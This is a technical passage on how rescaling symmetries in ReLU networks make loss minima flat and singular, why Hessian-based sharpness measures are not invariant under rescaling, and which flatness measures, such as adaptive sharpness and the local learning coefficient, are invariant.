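Newton's method replaces the gradient descent step with −H⁻¹∇L, which moves to the minimum of the loss's second-order approximation. The standard proof that it converges quickly assumes an invertible Hessian at the minimum of the loss. At a minimum of a ReLU network the Hessian has no inverse, and near one the inverse magnifies errors in the gradient. At w = 1, a = 0.99, the smaller eigenvalue of the Hessian is about 0.01, so Newton's method multiplies the corresponding part of the gradient by 100. The correct step there has length 0.007, but an error of 0.001 in that part of the gradient would shift it by 0.1. Just across the hyperbola, where aw is slightly more than 1, the smaller eigenvalue is negative and the second-order approximation has no minimum. Practical versions of the method therefore add a small positive number to the eigenvalues before inverting.

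The Laplace approximation fails more directly. Bayesian statistics averages predictions over all weight settings, in proportion to how well each agrees with the data and with prior assumptions. This requires integrals over weight space, and the Laplace approximation replaces the integrand with a Gaussian centred on a minimum. For m examples and P weights and biases, if we leave out the prior and constant factors,

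∫ exp(−mL(θ)) dθ ≈ exp(−mL(θ*)) (2π/m)^(P/2) / √(det H).

The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a single zero eigenvalue makes the right-hand side infinite. Adding the curvature of a prior that favours small weights to H can make the determinant positive. However, the prior alone then sets the width of the Gaussian in the flat directions, however much data there is, and the Gaussian stretches along the tangent rather than the curve of minima. At a distance of 1 along the tangent from w = 1, a = 1, the weights are about 1.71 and 0.29, and the network outputs 0.5 instead of 1.

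In small experiments, Murfet and colleagues froze the early layers of networks with three inputs, applied the Laplace approximation to the remaining layers, and measured how quickly the prediction error fell as the number of examples grew. When they applied it to the last two layers, which have a rescaling symmetry between them, the error was infinite in all four set-ups. When they applied it to the last layer alone, where they expected it to be sound, the errors were finite but still more than a hundred times those of a single trained network. Singularity therefore explains the infinite errors, but probably doesn't fully explain the large finite ones.

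Much of classical statistics also assumes an invertible matrix. A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite, and singular otherwise. The Fisher matrix measures how strongly small changes in the parameters change the predicted probabilities. For squared loss with Gaussian noise of fixed size, it is proportional to the Gauss–Newton matrix averaged over the data distribution. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) also calls individual parameter settings regular or singular, depending on whether the Fisher matrix is positive definite there. In that sense, a ReLU network is singular at all weights, except in the trivial case where every neuron's weights are zero.

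For regular models, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares models by adding a penalty of (P/2) log m to the training error summed over all examples. BIC is derived from the Laplace approximation, which is invalid for neural networks, so it has no justification for them. Its penalty would also count every weight. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) lists mixture models, hidden Markov models and factor analysis among the other common models for which the approximation is invalid.

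Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory extends the classical results to such models. It analyzes the loss around the whole set of best parameters, including places where the set crosses itself, rather than around a single point. As the tolerated error decreases, the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks roughly as a power of that error. The exponent, called the learning coefficient, replaces P/2 in the BIC. It equals P/2 for regular models and can be much smaller for singular ones. In the one-neuron network, P/2 is 1, but the learning coefficient is ½ because the loss rises in only one direction from the hyperbola.

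### How much of the flatness comes from rescaling

Flat directions also arise when a network has more weights than equations to satisfy. A network with P weights and k outputs must satisfy km equations to fit m examples exactly. If km is less than P, we expect the solutions to form a set of dimension P − km, just as one equation in three unknowns usually gives a surface. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this for one output and smooth activations. If zero loss is attainable, the zero-loss weights form a smooth set of dimension P − m, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the targets. At each point in this set, the Hessian has m positive eigenvalues and P − m zero eigenvalues. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) states the result for several outputs.

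Adding data cannot remove the flat direction that comes from rescaling. In the one-neuron network with one example, subtracting the number of equations from the number of weights gives dimension 2 − 1 = 1. Rescaling gives the same answer, so we cannot distinguish between the two explanations. With a second example, x = 2 with target 2, there are two equations for two weights, so counting gives dimension zero, but the minima are still the hyperbola aw = 1. If the second target is 2.1 instead, no weights fit both examples. The lowest possible loss is 0.0005, and the weights that reach it form another hyperbola, aw = 1.04.

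The two counts overlap, so they should not be added. The gradients of the km outputs span a space of at most km dimensions. They are all perpendicular to the N rescaling directions, so this space also has at most P − N dimensions. The remaining dimensions of the P-dimensional parameter space form the null space, the set of directions in which no output changes to first order. The null space can be larger than both limits require, because some gradients may be linear combinations of others. The essay *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* attributes such dependence to networks that discard information. If two training inputs produce the same activations at some layer, their outputs have identical gradients with respect to the parameters of all later layers.

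The Hessian can have many eigenvalues at or near zero even when samples far outnumber parameters. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, found this in small ReLU networks trained on points drawn from several Gaussian clusters, and also for the expected loss, which corresponds to unlimited data. Arjevani attributes these eigenvalues to the network being a slightly altered version of a more symmetric reference network. The symmetry forces many eigenvalues of the reference Hessian to be exactly zero, and the alteration moves them only a little. These symmetries belong to the Hessian itself, and rescaling and permutation do not account for them.

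Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured what share of the flat directions comes from rescaling. Their smaller ReLU network has 256 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and 10 outputs, for a total of 25,418 weights and biases. They trained it with squared loss on all 60,000 MNIST images until it misclassified at most 0.1% of them, then computed the null space of the output gradients on 10,000 images. With 10 outputs per image, this gives 100,000 equations, about four times the number of parameters, so one would expect no flat directions from the count alone.

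They also constructed a large set of straight flat directions. Moving along any combination of these directions leaves the outputs on the 10,000 images exactly constant as long as no neuron switches on or off for any image. The table gives the number of dimensions for three training runs and for one run with leaky ReLU.

| Network | Null space | Rescaling | Straight flat directions | Both together | Left over |
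|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, run 1 | 3,221 | 192 | 3,036 | 3,203 | 18 |
| ReLU, run 2 | 3,283 | 192 | 3,102 | 3,277 | 6 |
| ReLU, run 3 | 3,824 | 192 | 3,621 | 3,777 | 47 |
| Leaky ReLU | 1,211 | 192 | 866 | 1,058 | 153 |

Rescaling accounts for 5% to 6% of the null space in the ReLU networks and 16% in the leaky ReLU network. Most rescaling directions are not among the straight directions, because rescaling orbits are curved. Dead neurons are an exception, since their incoming and outgoing weights can both change freely, and they probably account for the small overlap between the two sets of directions in the ReLU networks.

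Strictly speaking, these are null spaces of the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals the Hessian only when the fit is exact. After 500 epochs (passes through the training data), Lanzillotta and Hofmann found that the straight directions contained practically all of the Hessian's null space but only 95% of the Gauss–Newton matrix's. The missing 5% is about the share of the rescaling directions. This would be expected if the small remaining gradient had moved the Hessian's rescaling eigenvalues slightly away from zero.

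The straight directions have three sources, which Lanzillotta and Hofmann separated one layer at a time in networks with 128 neurons per layer. First, the inputs to a layer sometimes never vary in certain directions, so the weights that would respond to those directions have no effect. Second, changing a neuron's output sometimes doesn't change what the later layers compute. Third, many neurons are active on only some of the images. The incoming weights of such a neuron can change in any way that affects its sums only on the other images.

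When training error fell to 0.1%, or soon after, the third source made up 76% to 91% of the flat directions in the second hidden layer and 32% to 64% in the third. Dead neurons became much more common later. After 500 epochs, 75 to 86 of the 128 neurons in the third hidden layer were inactive on all 10,000 images.

Unlike rescaling, these sources depend on the data, so new inputs could in principle remove the flat directions. But when Lanzillotta and Hofmann doubled the set of images without retraining the network, 94% to 99% of the flat directions in the hidden layers remained.

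These counts include only eigenvalues that are zero up to numerical precision. Many more are small, and *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) traces most of these to the larger symmetry of linear networks. Kühn and Rosenow examined the Hessian at a global minimum of a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and 3 outputs, which has 460 weights. Without an activation function, inserting any invertible 20 × 20 matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the output unchanged, so 400 eigenvalues are exactly zero. Kühn and Rosenow then changed the activation gradually from linear to ReLU. The 20 eigenvalues that correspond to rescaling stayed at zero. Nearly all of the other 380 grew in proportion to the square of the activation's deviation from linearity and were still small at the full ReLU.

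They found a similar pattern in a ReLU network with 410,880 weights trained on CIFAR-10. After they standardized the main directions of variation in the inputs, the corresponding linear network had only 900 strongly curved directions. The 5,000 leading eigenvectors of the ReLU network's Hessian covered 95% of these, so the linear network's loss was flat or nearly flat along almost all of the remaining 400,000 or so directions. Rescaling accounts for 256 of those, one for each hidden neuron.

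## How rescaling changes sharpness but not the function

All the minima on an orbit have the same loss. The Hessian at each minimum has some eigenvalues equal to zero, but its other eigenvalues vary along the orbit. Dinh and colleagues used this variation to show that networks computing the same function can differ without limit in several popular measures of flatness.

### Derivatives along an orbit

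Let S be the diagonal matrix of the factors by which a rescaling multiplies the weights and biases, and let D now stand for the diagonal matrix of their inverses. The function stays the same, so L(Sθ) = L(θ) for all weights θ. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives S∇L(Sθ) = ∇L(θ), and multiplying by D gives

∇L(Sθ) = D∇L(θ).

Differentiating again gives S H(Sθ) S = H(θ), so

H(Sθ) = D H(θ) D.

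Doubling a weight therefore halves its entry in the gradient and divides its second derivative by four. Both rules hold wherever the derivatives exist, not only at minima.

At w = 1, a = 0.5, the gradient of the one-neuron loss is (−0.25, −0.5). Rescaling by 2 leads to w = 2, a = 0.25, where the gradient is (−0.125, −1). For the Hessian, start from the minimum w = 1, a = 1, where H = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] has eigenvalues 0 and 2. Rescaling by 10 leads to the minimum w = 10, a = 0.1. The diagonal entries of D are 0.1 and 10, so the new Hessian is

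D H D = [[0.01, 1], [1, 100]],

with eigenvalues 0 and 100.01. The sharpness has gone up fifty-fold, although both networks compute max(x, 0). The reason is that the hidden neuron's output is now ten times as large. A small change in a therefore changes the network's output by ten times as much, and raises the loss by a hundred times as much.

D is invertible, so D H D has the same numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues as H (Sylvester's law of inertia). Rescaling therefore keeps the number of flat directions the same and only changes how strongly the loss curves in the other directions.

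Rescaling a neuron can also make the gradient arbitrarily large, provided the gradient with respect to that neuron's weights is not zero. Dinh and colleagues point out that some proofs about how well SGD generalizes assume the slope of the loss is bounded, which is not true for these networks.

### Minima as sharp as we like

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no biases, Dinh and colleagues prove that every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has minima of any greater sharpness on its orbit. A minimum's Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so if it is not zero, its trace (the sum of its eigenvalues, and also of its diagonal entries) is positive, and at least one diagonal entry γ is too. Rescaling all the hidden neurons by c changes γ to c²γ if it belongs to an outgoing weight, or to γ/c² if it belongs to an incoming weight. Either way, we can choose c to make this entry as large as we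 like. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as every diagonal entry, so it grows too, and so does the trace. In the one-neuron network, rescaling (1, 1) by 1,000 gives a sharpness of just over a million.

Some definitions of flatness allow a few large Hessian eigenvalues as long as most are small. In deep networks, rescaling can make a minimum fail these definitions too. Dinh and colleagues prove that if the Hessian at a minimum has r non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, a layerwise rescaling can make at least r − m eigenvalues larger than any given number.

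Their proof uses inequalities for the singular values of matrix products, but there is a shorter argument. Suppose the last layer has the fewest weights. Divide the weights of all the other layers by β > 1, and multiply those of the last layer by β^(K−1) to compensate. By the D H D rule, this multiplies the other layers' block of the Hessian by β². Deleting the last layer's n_K rows and columns from the Hessian leaves this block. Since the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, the deletion lowers its rank r by at most n_K. The block therefore has at least r − n_K positive eigenvalues, which all grow like β². The i-th largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as that of such a block, so at least r − n_K eigenvalues of the full Hessian grow without limit as β increases.

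In the one-neuron network, r and min(n_k) are both 1, so this theorem gives no guarantee. In larger networks it can cover most of the eigenvalues. In the first ReLU run of Lanzillotta and Hofmann, the output gradients on 10,000 images spanned 25,418 − 3,221 = 22,197 dimensions. If the network fit those images exactly, its Hessian on them would have rank 22,197. The output layer is the smallest, with 640 weights and 10 biases. The argument above also works with hidden biases, because their entries in D are at least β. Rescaling could therefore make at least 22,197 − 650 = 21,547 of the 25,418 eigenvalues, about 85%, as large as we like.

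### Regions of infinite volume

Dinh and colleagues make Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of flatness precise by measuring the volume of the largest connected region that contains the minimum and in which the loss is less than ε above its value at the minimum. They prove that this volume is infinite for any network with one hidden layer in which neither layer's weights are all zero.

The region contains a small box around the minimum, with some volume v. If the two layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, rescaling all hidden neurons by c multiplies the volume of the box by c^(n₁−n₂) without changing the loss at any of its points. The volume therefore grows without limit as c goes to infinity if n₁ > n₂, or as c goes to zero if n₁ < n₂. If n₁ = n₂, every rescaled box has volume v. A large enough c moves the box so far that it no longer overlaps the original, and repeating this rescaling gives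 infinitely many separate boxes of volume v. The orbits connect these boxes, so they all belong to the same region.

In the one-neuron network, take the square where w and a are both between 0.9 and 1.1. Its area is 0.04, and the loss inside it is at most about 0.022. Rescaling by 2 gives a rectangle with w between 1.8 and 2.2 and a between 0.45 and 0.55. Rescaling by 4 gives one with w between 3.6 and 4.4 and a between 0.225 and 0.275. The rectangles get longer and thinner, but each has an area of 0.04 and none overlap.

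By this measure, all minima are equally flat. Comparing the volumes of real networks therefore requires limiting the region or counting distant weights less.

### The highest loss nearby

Dinh and colleagues also analyze a version of Keskar and colleagues' sharpness measure that uses a ball instead of a box. This measure, ε-sharpness, is proportional to the largest increase in loss within distance ε of the minimum, divided by one plus the loss at the minimum.

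Rescaling the network until its first layer has norm ε can make this measure large. The ball then contains a point where the first layer is zero and the other weights are unchanged. At that point the network gives the same output for every input, so the highest loss in the ball is at least that of the best constant function. For example, with ε = 0.1, rescaling (1, 1) to (0.1, 10) gives a minimum whose ball contains (0, 10), where the loss is 0.5. Within the same distance of (1, 1), the loss stays below 0.011. The original box measure has the same weakness, because its box extends at least ε in every direction.

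Keskar and colleagues also used a variant that searches only within a random low-dimensional subspace through the minimum. Dinh and colleagues could not show a similar problem for this variant, because their proof needs a point where the whole first layer is zero, and a random subspace almost never contains one. With squared loss, however, a more extreme rescaling raises this measure too. When the incoming weights are tiny and the outgoing ones huge, even a random step in the incoming weights changes the output a lot. For example, a step of length 0.1 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) from (w, a) = (1, 1) raises the loss to about 0.010. The same step from (0.01, 100) leads to (0.07, 100.08), where the loss is about 18.

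### A lower limit but no upper limit

A minimum can always be made sharper by rescaling, but it cannot always be made flatter. On the hyperbola aw = 1, the sharpness is

a² + w² = (w − a)² + 2aw = (w − a)² + 2.

It is therefore never below 2, and it equals 2 only at w = a = 1.

More generally, let A be the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries for a neuron's incoming weights and bias, and B the sum for its outgoing weights. Rescaling the neuron by c changes the total from A + B to A/c² + c²B. If A and B are both positive, this total is lowest when c⁴ = A/B, where it equals 2√(AB). At (10, 0.1), A is 0.01 and B is 100, so the total is lowest when c = 0.1, which returns the weights to (1, 1).

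Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, found the exact lower limit for deep linear networks, which have no activation function. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1, and that no hidden layer is too narrow to fit the best linear map. Let σ be the largest factor by which that map stretches any input. If the squared loss includes the factor ½, the flattest minimum of a network with K layers has sharpness

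K σ^(2−2/K).

With K = 2 and σ = 1, this is 2, as in the one-neuron network. The limit applies to all global minima, including those that rescaling cannot turn into one another.

The formula can be derived for a chain with one neuron per layer. Let the weights w₁, …, w_K have a positive product τ that fits the data exactly. The derivative of the output with respect to wⱼ, at input 1, is τ/wⱼ, so the Hessian's only non-zero eigenvalue, which is the sharpness, is τ²(1/w₁² + … + 1/w_K²). The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean, so the sharpness is at least Kτ^(2−2/K), with equality only when all the weights have the same absolute value. For τ = 8 and three layers, the weights 2, 2, 2 give a sharpness of 48, and the weights 1, 2, 4 give 84.

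The flattest chains are therefore balanced. The imbalance of a neuron is the squared norm of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights, and a balanced neuron has imbalance zero. At (10, 0.1), for example, the imbalance is 100 − 0.01 = 99.99. In wider linear networks, Mulayoff and Michaeli found that the flattest minima are only nearly balanced. At these minima, the input that the network stretches most is stretched by the same factor, σ^(1/K), in every layer, but for other inputs the factor can vary between layers.

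Biases can also make the flattest point differ from the balanced one. If we add a trainable hidden bias to the one-neuron network and set it to zero, the sharpness along the orbit becomes 2a² + w², because the bias has the same second derivative as w. The sharpness is 3 at the balanced point, where a = w = 1, but reaches its minimum of about 2.83 at w ≈ 1.19 and a ≈ 0.84.

For ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer, Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, proved a lower limit that depends on the function. The graph of such a function consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks. If the network fits the data exactly and no kink coincides with a training input, then every weight setting that gives this function satisfies

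λ_max ≥ 1 + 2 Σ |change of slope at the kink| · g(position of the kink).

The sum runs over all kinks. The training inputs determine the weighting g, which tends to be largest near the middle of the data and is zero outside its range. With two training inputs, at −1 and 1, g is about 0.354 for a kink at 0. If the slope changes by 10 at that kink, every weight setting that produces this function has a sharpness of at least 8.07.

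Low sharpness is therefore more informative about a network's function than high sharpness. A network with low sharpness cannot have a function that bends abruptly in the middle of the training data, whereas high sharpness may come from the function or just from the scaling of the weights.

### The largest stable learning rate

A change in sharpness can affect gradient descent even when the function stays the same. As with a quadratic loss, gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if the learning rate η is below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

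| Minimum (w, a) | Sharpness | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose we train with η = 0.1 from w = 1, a = 1.1. The error aw − 1 starts at 0.1 and falls by about a fifth at each step. From w = 10, a = 0.11, the error also starts at 0.1, but the first three steps change a to 0.01, then 0.91, then −7.2. The fourth step makes w negative, so the neuron outputs zero on the training example from then on.

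If the learning rate is only slightly too large, training can instead move to a flatter region near the orbit and settle there. With η = 0.25, the minimum (3, ⅓) is just unstable. Starting from w = 3, a = 0.34, the loss climbs from 0.0002 to about 0.37 in 17 steps. It then falls, and the weights settle near (2.56, 0.39), where the sharpness is 6.7, below the limit 2/η = 8. Mulayoff and Michaeli show similar behaviour in a linear network with two weights.

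The lower limit on sharpness puts an upper limit on the learning rate η. In the one-neuron network, no minimum is stable if η is above 1. In *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, Marion and Chizat (2024) extended the lower limit on sharpness to correlated inputs for networks with one output. In their experiments, training failed when η exceeded 2 divided by that limit. With a smaller η, training succeeded from a wide range of initial weights, even when the initial sharpness was far above 2/η.

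The rule η < 2/λ_max comes from the second-order approximation, so it describes training only near a minimum. Marion and Chizat note that neural networks often train at the "edge of stability", where the sharpness oscillates around 2/η while the loss falls unevenly.

Moving to a flatter point on the orbit allows larger training steps, but *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) notes that rescaling cannot improve the conditioning (the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures) of every minimum. For example, the sharpness of (1, 1) is already as low as rescaling can make it.

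The learning rate also restricts which functions training can settle on, because at learning rate η a function must have at least one weight setting with sharpness of at most 2/η. At learning rates greater than 0.248, training therefore cannot settle on the function above with a slope change of 10. In *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks*, Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues (2023) proved a similar restriction for networks with several inputs. They also found that training such networks with larger learning rates produced smoother functions.

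### What follows for generalization

Suppose network A does better on new data than network B and is also flatter. Rescaling can make A sharper than B without changing any of A's predictions. The sharpness of a weight setting therefore cannot by itself explain how well a network generalizes.

Curvature may still be informative about the minima that training reaches, because the theorems above show only that very sharp versions of good networks exist, not that training finds them. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among minima found by standard algorithms, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. They conclude that flatness needs a more careful definition and has meaning only for a particular choice of parameters. For example, if we replaced each weight θᵢ by 10uᵢ and trained the uᵢ instead, every second derivative would be a hundred times larger, although the network could compute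 the same functions.

Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, tested what happens when training continues after a rescaling. They trained a small ReLU network on 500 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. About 500 epochs after the network had learned to classify every image correctly, they rescaled it by 5.9. The box measure of sharpness rose sharply, and the next SGD steps pushed the network away from its solution, so it began to make training errors. It soon returned to nearly the same function, and the sharpness fell again. Ordinary training would therefore be unlikely to stop at the rescaled weights.

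Zhang and colleagues also compared networks that all fitted the training data but performed differently on test data. They created these differences by adding different numbers of mislabelled examples during training. With plain SGD, flatter networks tended to generalize better, though with considerable scatter. When they trained the small network with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, this relationship could break down, even though test performance hardly changed. The same happened with Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find flat regions. Curvature can therefore be a useful predictor of generalization under one training method and a poor one under another, even when nobody rescales the weights by hand.

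Some sharpness also comes from what the network has to learn. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, 2025) found that in artificial classification tasks, a tighter boundary between the classes could increase sharpness even when the networks generalized perfectly.

In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined sharpness with the complexity of the trained network. They used versions of sharpness designed to withstand rescaling, and four measures of complexity. For each combination, they took pairs of networks in which one had both lower sharpness and lower complexity, and counted how often that network had the larger gap between test and training loss. Well-chosen combinations did well in most but not all settings. Sharpness measured over larger changes to the weights often worked much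 better than curvature at the minimum, which sometimes failed.

One complexity measure is the norm of the weights, which rescaling can make as large as we like. It could still help explain the generalization gap among networks trained in suitable ways, such as by SGD with weight decay.

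## Flatness measures that rescaling cannot change

Sharpness varies along an orbit because it uses steps of the same length regardless of the size of the weights. A step of 0.1 changes a weight of 10 by only 1%, but it can double a weight of 0.1 or reduce it to zero. A flatness measure can avoid this by measuring each step relative to the weights, assigning one value to the whole orbit, or using only quantities that rescaling doesn't change.

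### Steps in proportion to the weights

Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness in 2021, along with a training method that keeps it low. Its steps are proportional to the size of each weight. Cheng and colleagues express the idea through an adaptive Hessian,

H_ad = diag(|θ|) H diag(|θ|),

and use its largest eigenvalue or trace in place of those of H.

A rescaling S turns H into DHD, where D is the inverse of S, and turns diag(|θ|) into S diag(|θ|). Each S cancels a D in the product H_ad = diag(|θ|) H diag(|θ|), so no entry of H_ad changes. This holds with a separate factor for each neuron and with biases included, so neither neuron-wise nor layerwise rescaling changes adaptive sharpness. For the one-neuron network, H_ad is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] at every point of the hyperbola aw = 1, with eigenvalues 0 and 2.

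The same holds for steps too large for the Hessian to describe. Raising both weights by 10% takes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11). In both cases the product is 1.21 and the loss is about 0.022. Cheng and colleagues therefore also use a finite-scale version, which changes each weight by a random percentage and averages the increase in loss. Proportional steps never move a weight that is exactly zero, so its curvature doesn't count.

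Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, arrived at a related measure by asking how a network reacts to changes in its features. Write the network as g(Wφ(x)), where φ(x) is the vector of features that reaches one chosen weight matrix W, and g is everything after it. For any matrix A,

W(φ + Aφ) = (W + WA)φ,

so changing the features in proportion to their size has the same effect as changing W in proportion to its size. Suppose A is a small number δ times a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). At a minimum, the loss then rises on average by about δ²κ/(2k), where k is the number of features and

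κ = Σ_{s,t} (w_s · w_t) Tr(H_st).

Here w_s is row s of W, and H_st contains the second derivatives with respect to rows s and t. Petzka and colleagues call κ relative flatness, although a large value means a sharp minimum. For the output layer of the one-neuron network, κ = a² · w², which is 1 all along the hyperbola.

Relative flatness survives layerwise rescaling, but neuron-wise rescaling of the features can change it. Suppose a network has two identical hidden neurons with all weights equal to 1, and one training example x = 1 with target 2. The output layer's relative flatness κ is then (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 changes the features to (10, 1) and the outgoing weights to (0.1, 1), so κ becomes 101 × 1.01 ≈ 102. Petzka and colleagues fix this by first rescaling each feature to a standard size. Their theorem divides each feature by its variance over the training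 set, but it should divide by the standard deviation, because the variance grows with the square of the rescaling factor.

A third measure removes scale by division. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, take the Hessian of one layer and divide its eigenvalues by their sum, which gives shares pᵢ that add up to one. Their measure is

−(1/(1 − α)) log Σᵢ pᵢ^α,

the negative of the Rényi entropy of the shares. The order α is a positive number other than 1 that sets how much the largest shares count. The measure is zero if a single direction has all the curvature, and lowest if the curvature is spread evenly. In the one-neuron network each layer has only one weight, so the value is always zero.

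Layerwise rescaling multiplies all of a layer's eigenvalues by the same number, so each eigenvalue's share of their sum stays the same. Neuron-wise rescaling can change these shares, and therefore the measure. For example, the network max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) fits the training examples x = 1 and x = −1 with target 1, and each neuron is active on one of them. The Hessian for the two outgoing weights has eigenvalues ½ and ½, so with α = 2 the measure is −log 2 ≈ −0.69. After rescaling the first neuron by 10, the eigenvalues are 50 and ½, and the measure is about −0.02.

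### One value for each orbit

We can also assign a single number to the whole orbit, such as the smallest Hessian trace on it. Neuron-wise rescaling cannot change this number because it only moves the weights within the orbit. On the hyperbola aw = 1, the smallest trace is 2, at (1, 1).

In deep networks this minimum has no simple formula, but it is not hard to find. If each rescaling factor is written as λ_v = e^(z_v), the trace becomes a sum of exponentials of linear functions of the z's, with the original diagonal entries as coefficients. At a minimum of the loss these entries are nonnegative, so the sum is convex and descent cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not global.

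For one hidden layer, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, worked out the smallest trace for networks without biases that fit their data exactly. With ReLUs and Gaussian inputs of dimension d, it is about

√d · Σⱼ |aⱼ|,

once every neuron has incoming weights of norm 1. This follows from the earlier expression 2√(AB) for a single neuron. The neuron is active on about half the inputs, so A is about aⱼ²d/2 and B about ½. The orbit's flatness therefore depends on the outgoing weights through the sum of their absolute values.

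A more geometric approach treats each orbit as a single point and measures curvature on the space of orbits. In the one-neuron network with positive weights, the product p = aw labels the orbits. Measuring curvature also requires a distance between orbits. One option is to give a small change (dw, da) the length √((dw/w)² + (da/a)²), which rescaling preserves, and to count only the part of the change perpendicular to the orbit. The curvature at p = 1 is then 2, the same as adaptive sharpness. Another option is to use the difference in p. The loss is ½(p − 1)², so the curvature is then 1.

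The choice matters when we compare different functions. If the training target is τ instead of 1, the curvature is 2τ² under the first distance and still 1 under the second, while the smallest Hessian trace on the orbit is 2τ. The minimum that computes 3·max(x, 0) is therefore nine times as sharp as the one that computes max(x, 0) by the first measure, equally sharp by the second and three times as sharp by the third. All three measures are invariant under rescaling, so we cannot use invariance to choose between them.

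The geometric approach has the advantage of extending to larger symmetries. In an attention layer, an invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between the query and key matrices without changing the layer's output. The geometric approach then needs a distance that all such changes preserve. Adaptive sharpness treats each weight separately, so it can change when the inserted matrix mixes weights.

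### Path products and outputs

Neuron-wise rescaling does not change any quantity computed only from path products. The path norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared path products, is one such quantity. It equals |aw| = 1 on the hyperbola. In the earlier two-neuron example, the path products are 6, −½, −3, 2 and 1, so the path norm is about 7.09 for both versions.

The product of the layers' spectral norms, which Cheng and colleagues list as scale-invariant, is invariant only under layerwise rescaling. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. In the network above with two identical neurons, the product is √2 · √2 = 2, and rescaling one neuron by 10 raises it to about 10.1.

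Cheng and colleagues also define a function norm, which is computed from the network's outputs rather than its weights. They run the network on a fixed set of inputs, subtract from each output vector its average over the classes, and take the square root of the sum of squares. Changing the weights without changing the function leaves this norm the same. Like the path norm, however, it measures the size of a function and not the flatness of a minimum.

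### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) does describe the region around a minimum, but through the way volumes shrink. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it from Watanabe's learning coefficient, which describes the whole set of best parameters. Take a small ball around a minimum θ*, and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in it whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

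V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

sometimes with an extra power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the LLC. Each halving of the tolerance ε makes the region smaller by a factor of 2^λ, so it takes about λ more bits to specify a point accurately enough. For u² + v² the LLC is 1, and for u²v⁴ it is ¼, because far more of the ball has a very low loss.

In the one-neuron network, the region is a strip along the hyperbola. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so the LLC is ½. The strip is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), which changes the constant c but not the exponent.

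The general proof works the same way. A smooth change of the weights with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants near the minimum, and such a factor cannot affect an exponent. Neuron-wise rescaling and many other changes of the weights therefore leave the LLC unchanged. This holds only in the limit of small ε, and the volume at any fixed ε can still change.

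Estimating the LLC is harder. With m training examples, Lau and colleagues sample weights θ near θ* with probability density proportional to

exp(−(m/ln m) L(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²),

where L is the average negative log-likelihood. The estimate is m/ln m times the average increase in L over the samples. To draw the samples, they take gradient steps on small batches and add random noise to each step.

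The term with γ keeps the samples near θ*, but it uses ordinary distance, which rescaling changes. Suppose the one-neuron network has 1,000 copies of its training example, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and γ = 100. Approximating the density by a Gaussian gives an estimate of 0.37 at (1, 1) and 0.50 at (10, 0.1), even with perfect sampling. The difference disappears as the number of examples grows.

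Sampling causes a bigger practical problem, because the loss at an extremely rescaled minimum is very steep in some directions and very shallow in others. The sampler must take tiny steps to remain stable, so it hardly moves in the shallow directions. Lau and colleagues therefore added a preconditioner, a matrix that gives each weight its own step size, in their rescaling test. They rescaled two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors α spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed the same up to sampling error.

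However, Lau and colleagues set the preconditioner by hand from the known value of α, with entries of α² for one layer and 1/α² for the other. The test therefore shows that the estimator can be invariant when it is given the right step sizes, not that it can find them. For real networks, where the right scaling is unknown, they say the preconditioner would have to be learned during sampling.

### The best bound on an orbit

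Rescaling also affects PAC-Bayes bounds, which are guarantees about test error for networks with random weights. Before seeing the data, one chooses a distribution P over the weights (the prior). After training, one chooses a second distribution Q (the posterior), usually centred on the trained weights. For m examples and any t > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average test error ≤ average training error + t/(8m) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/t.

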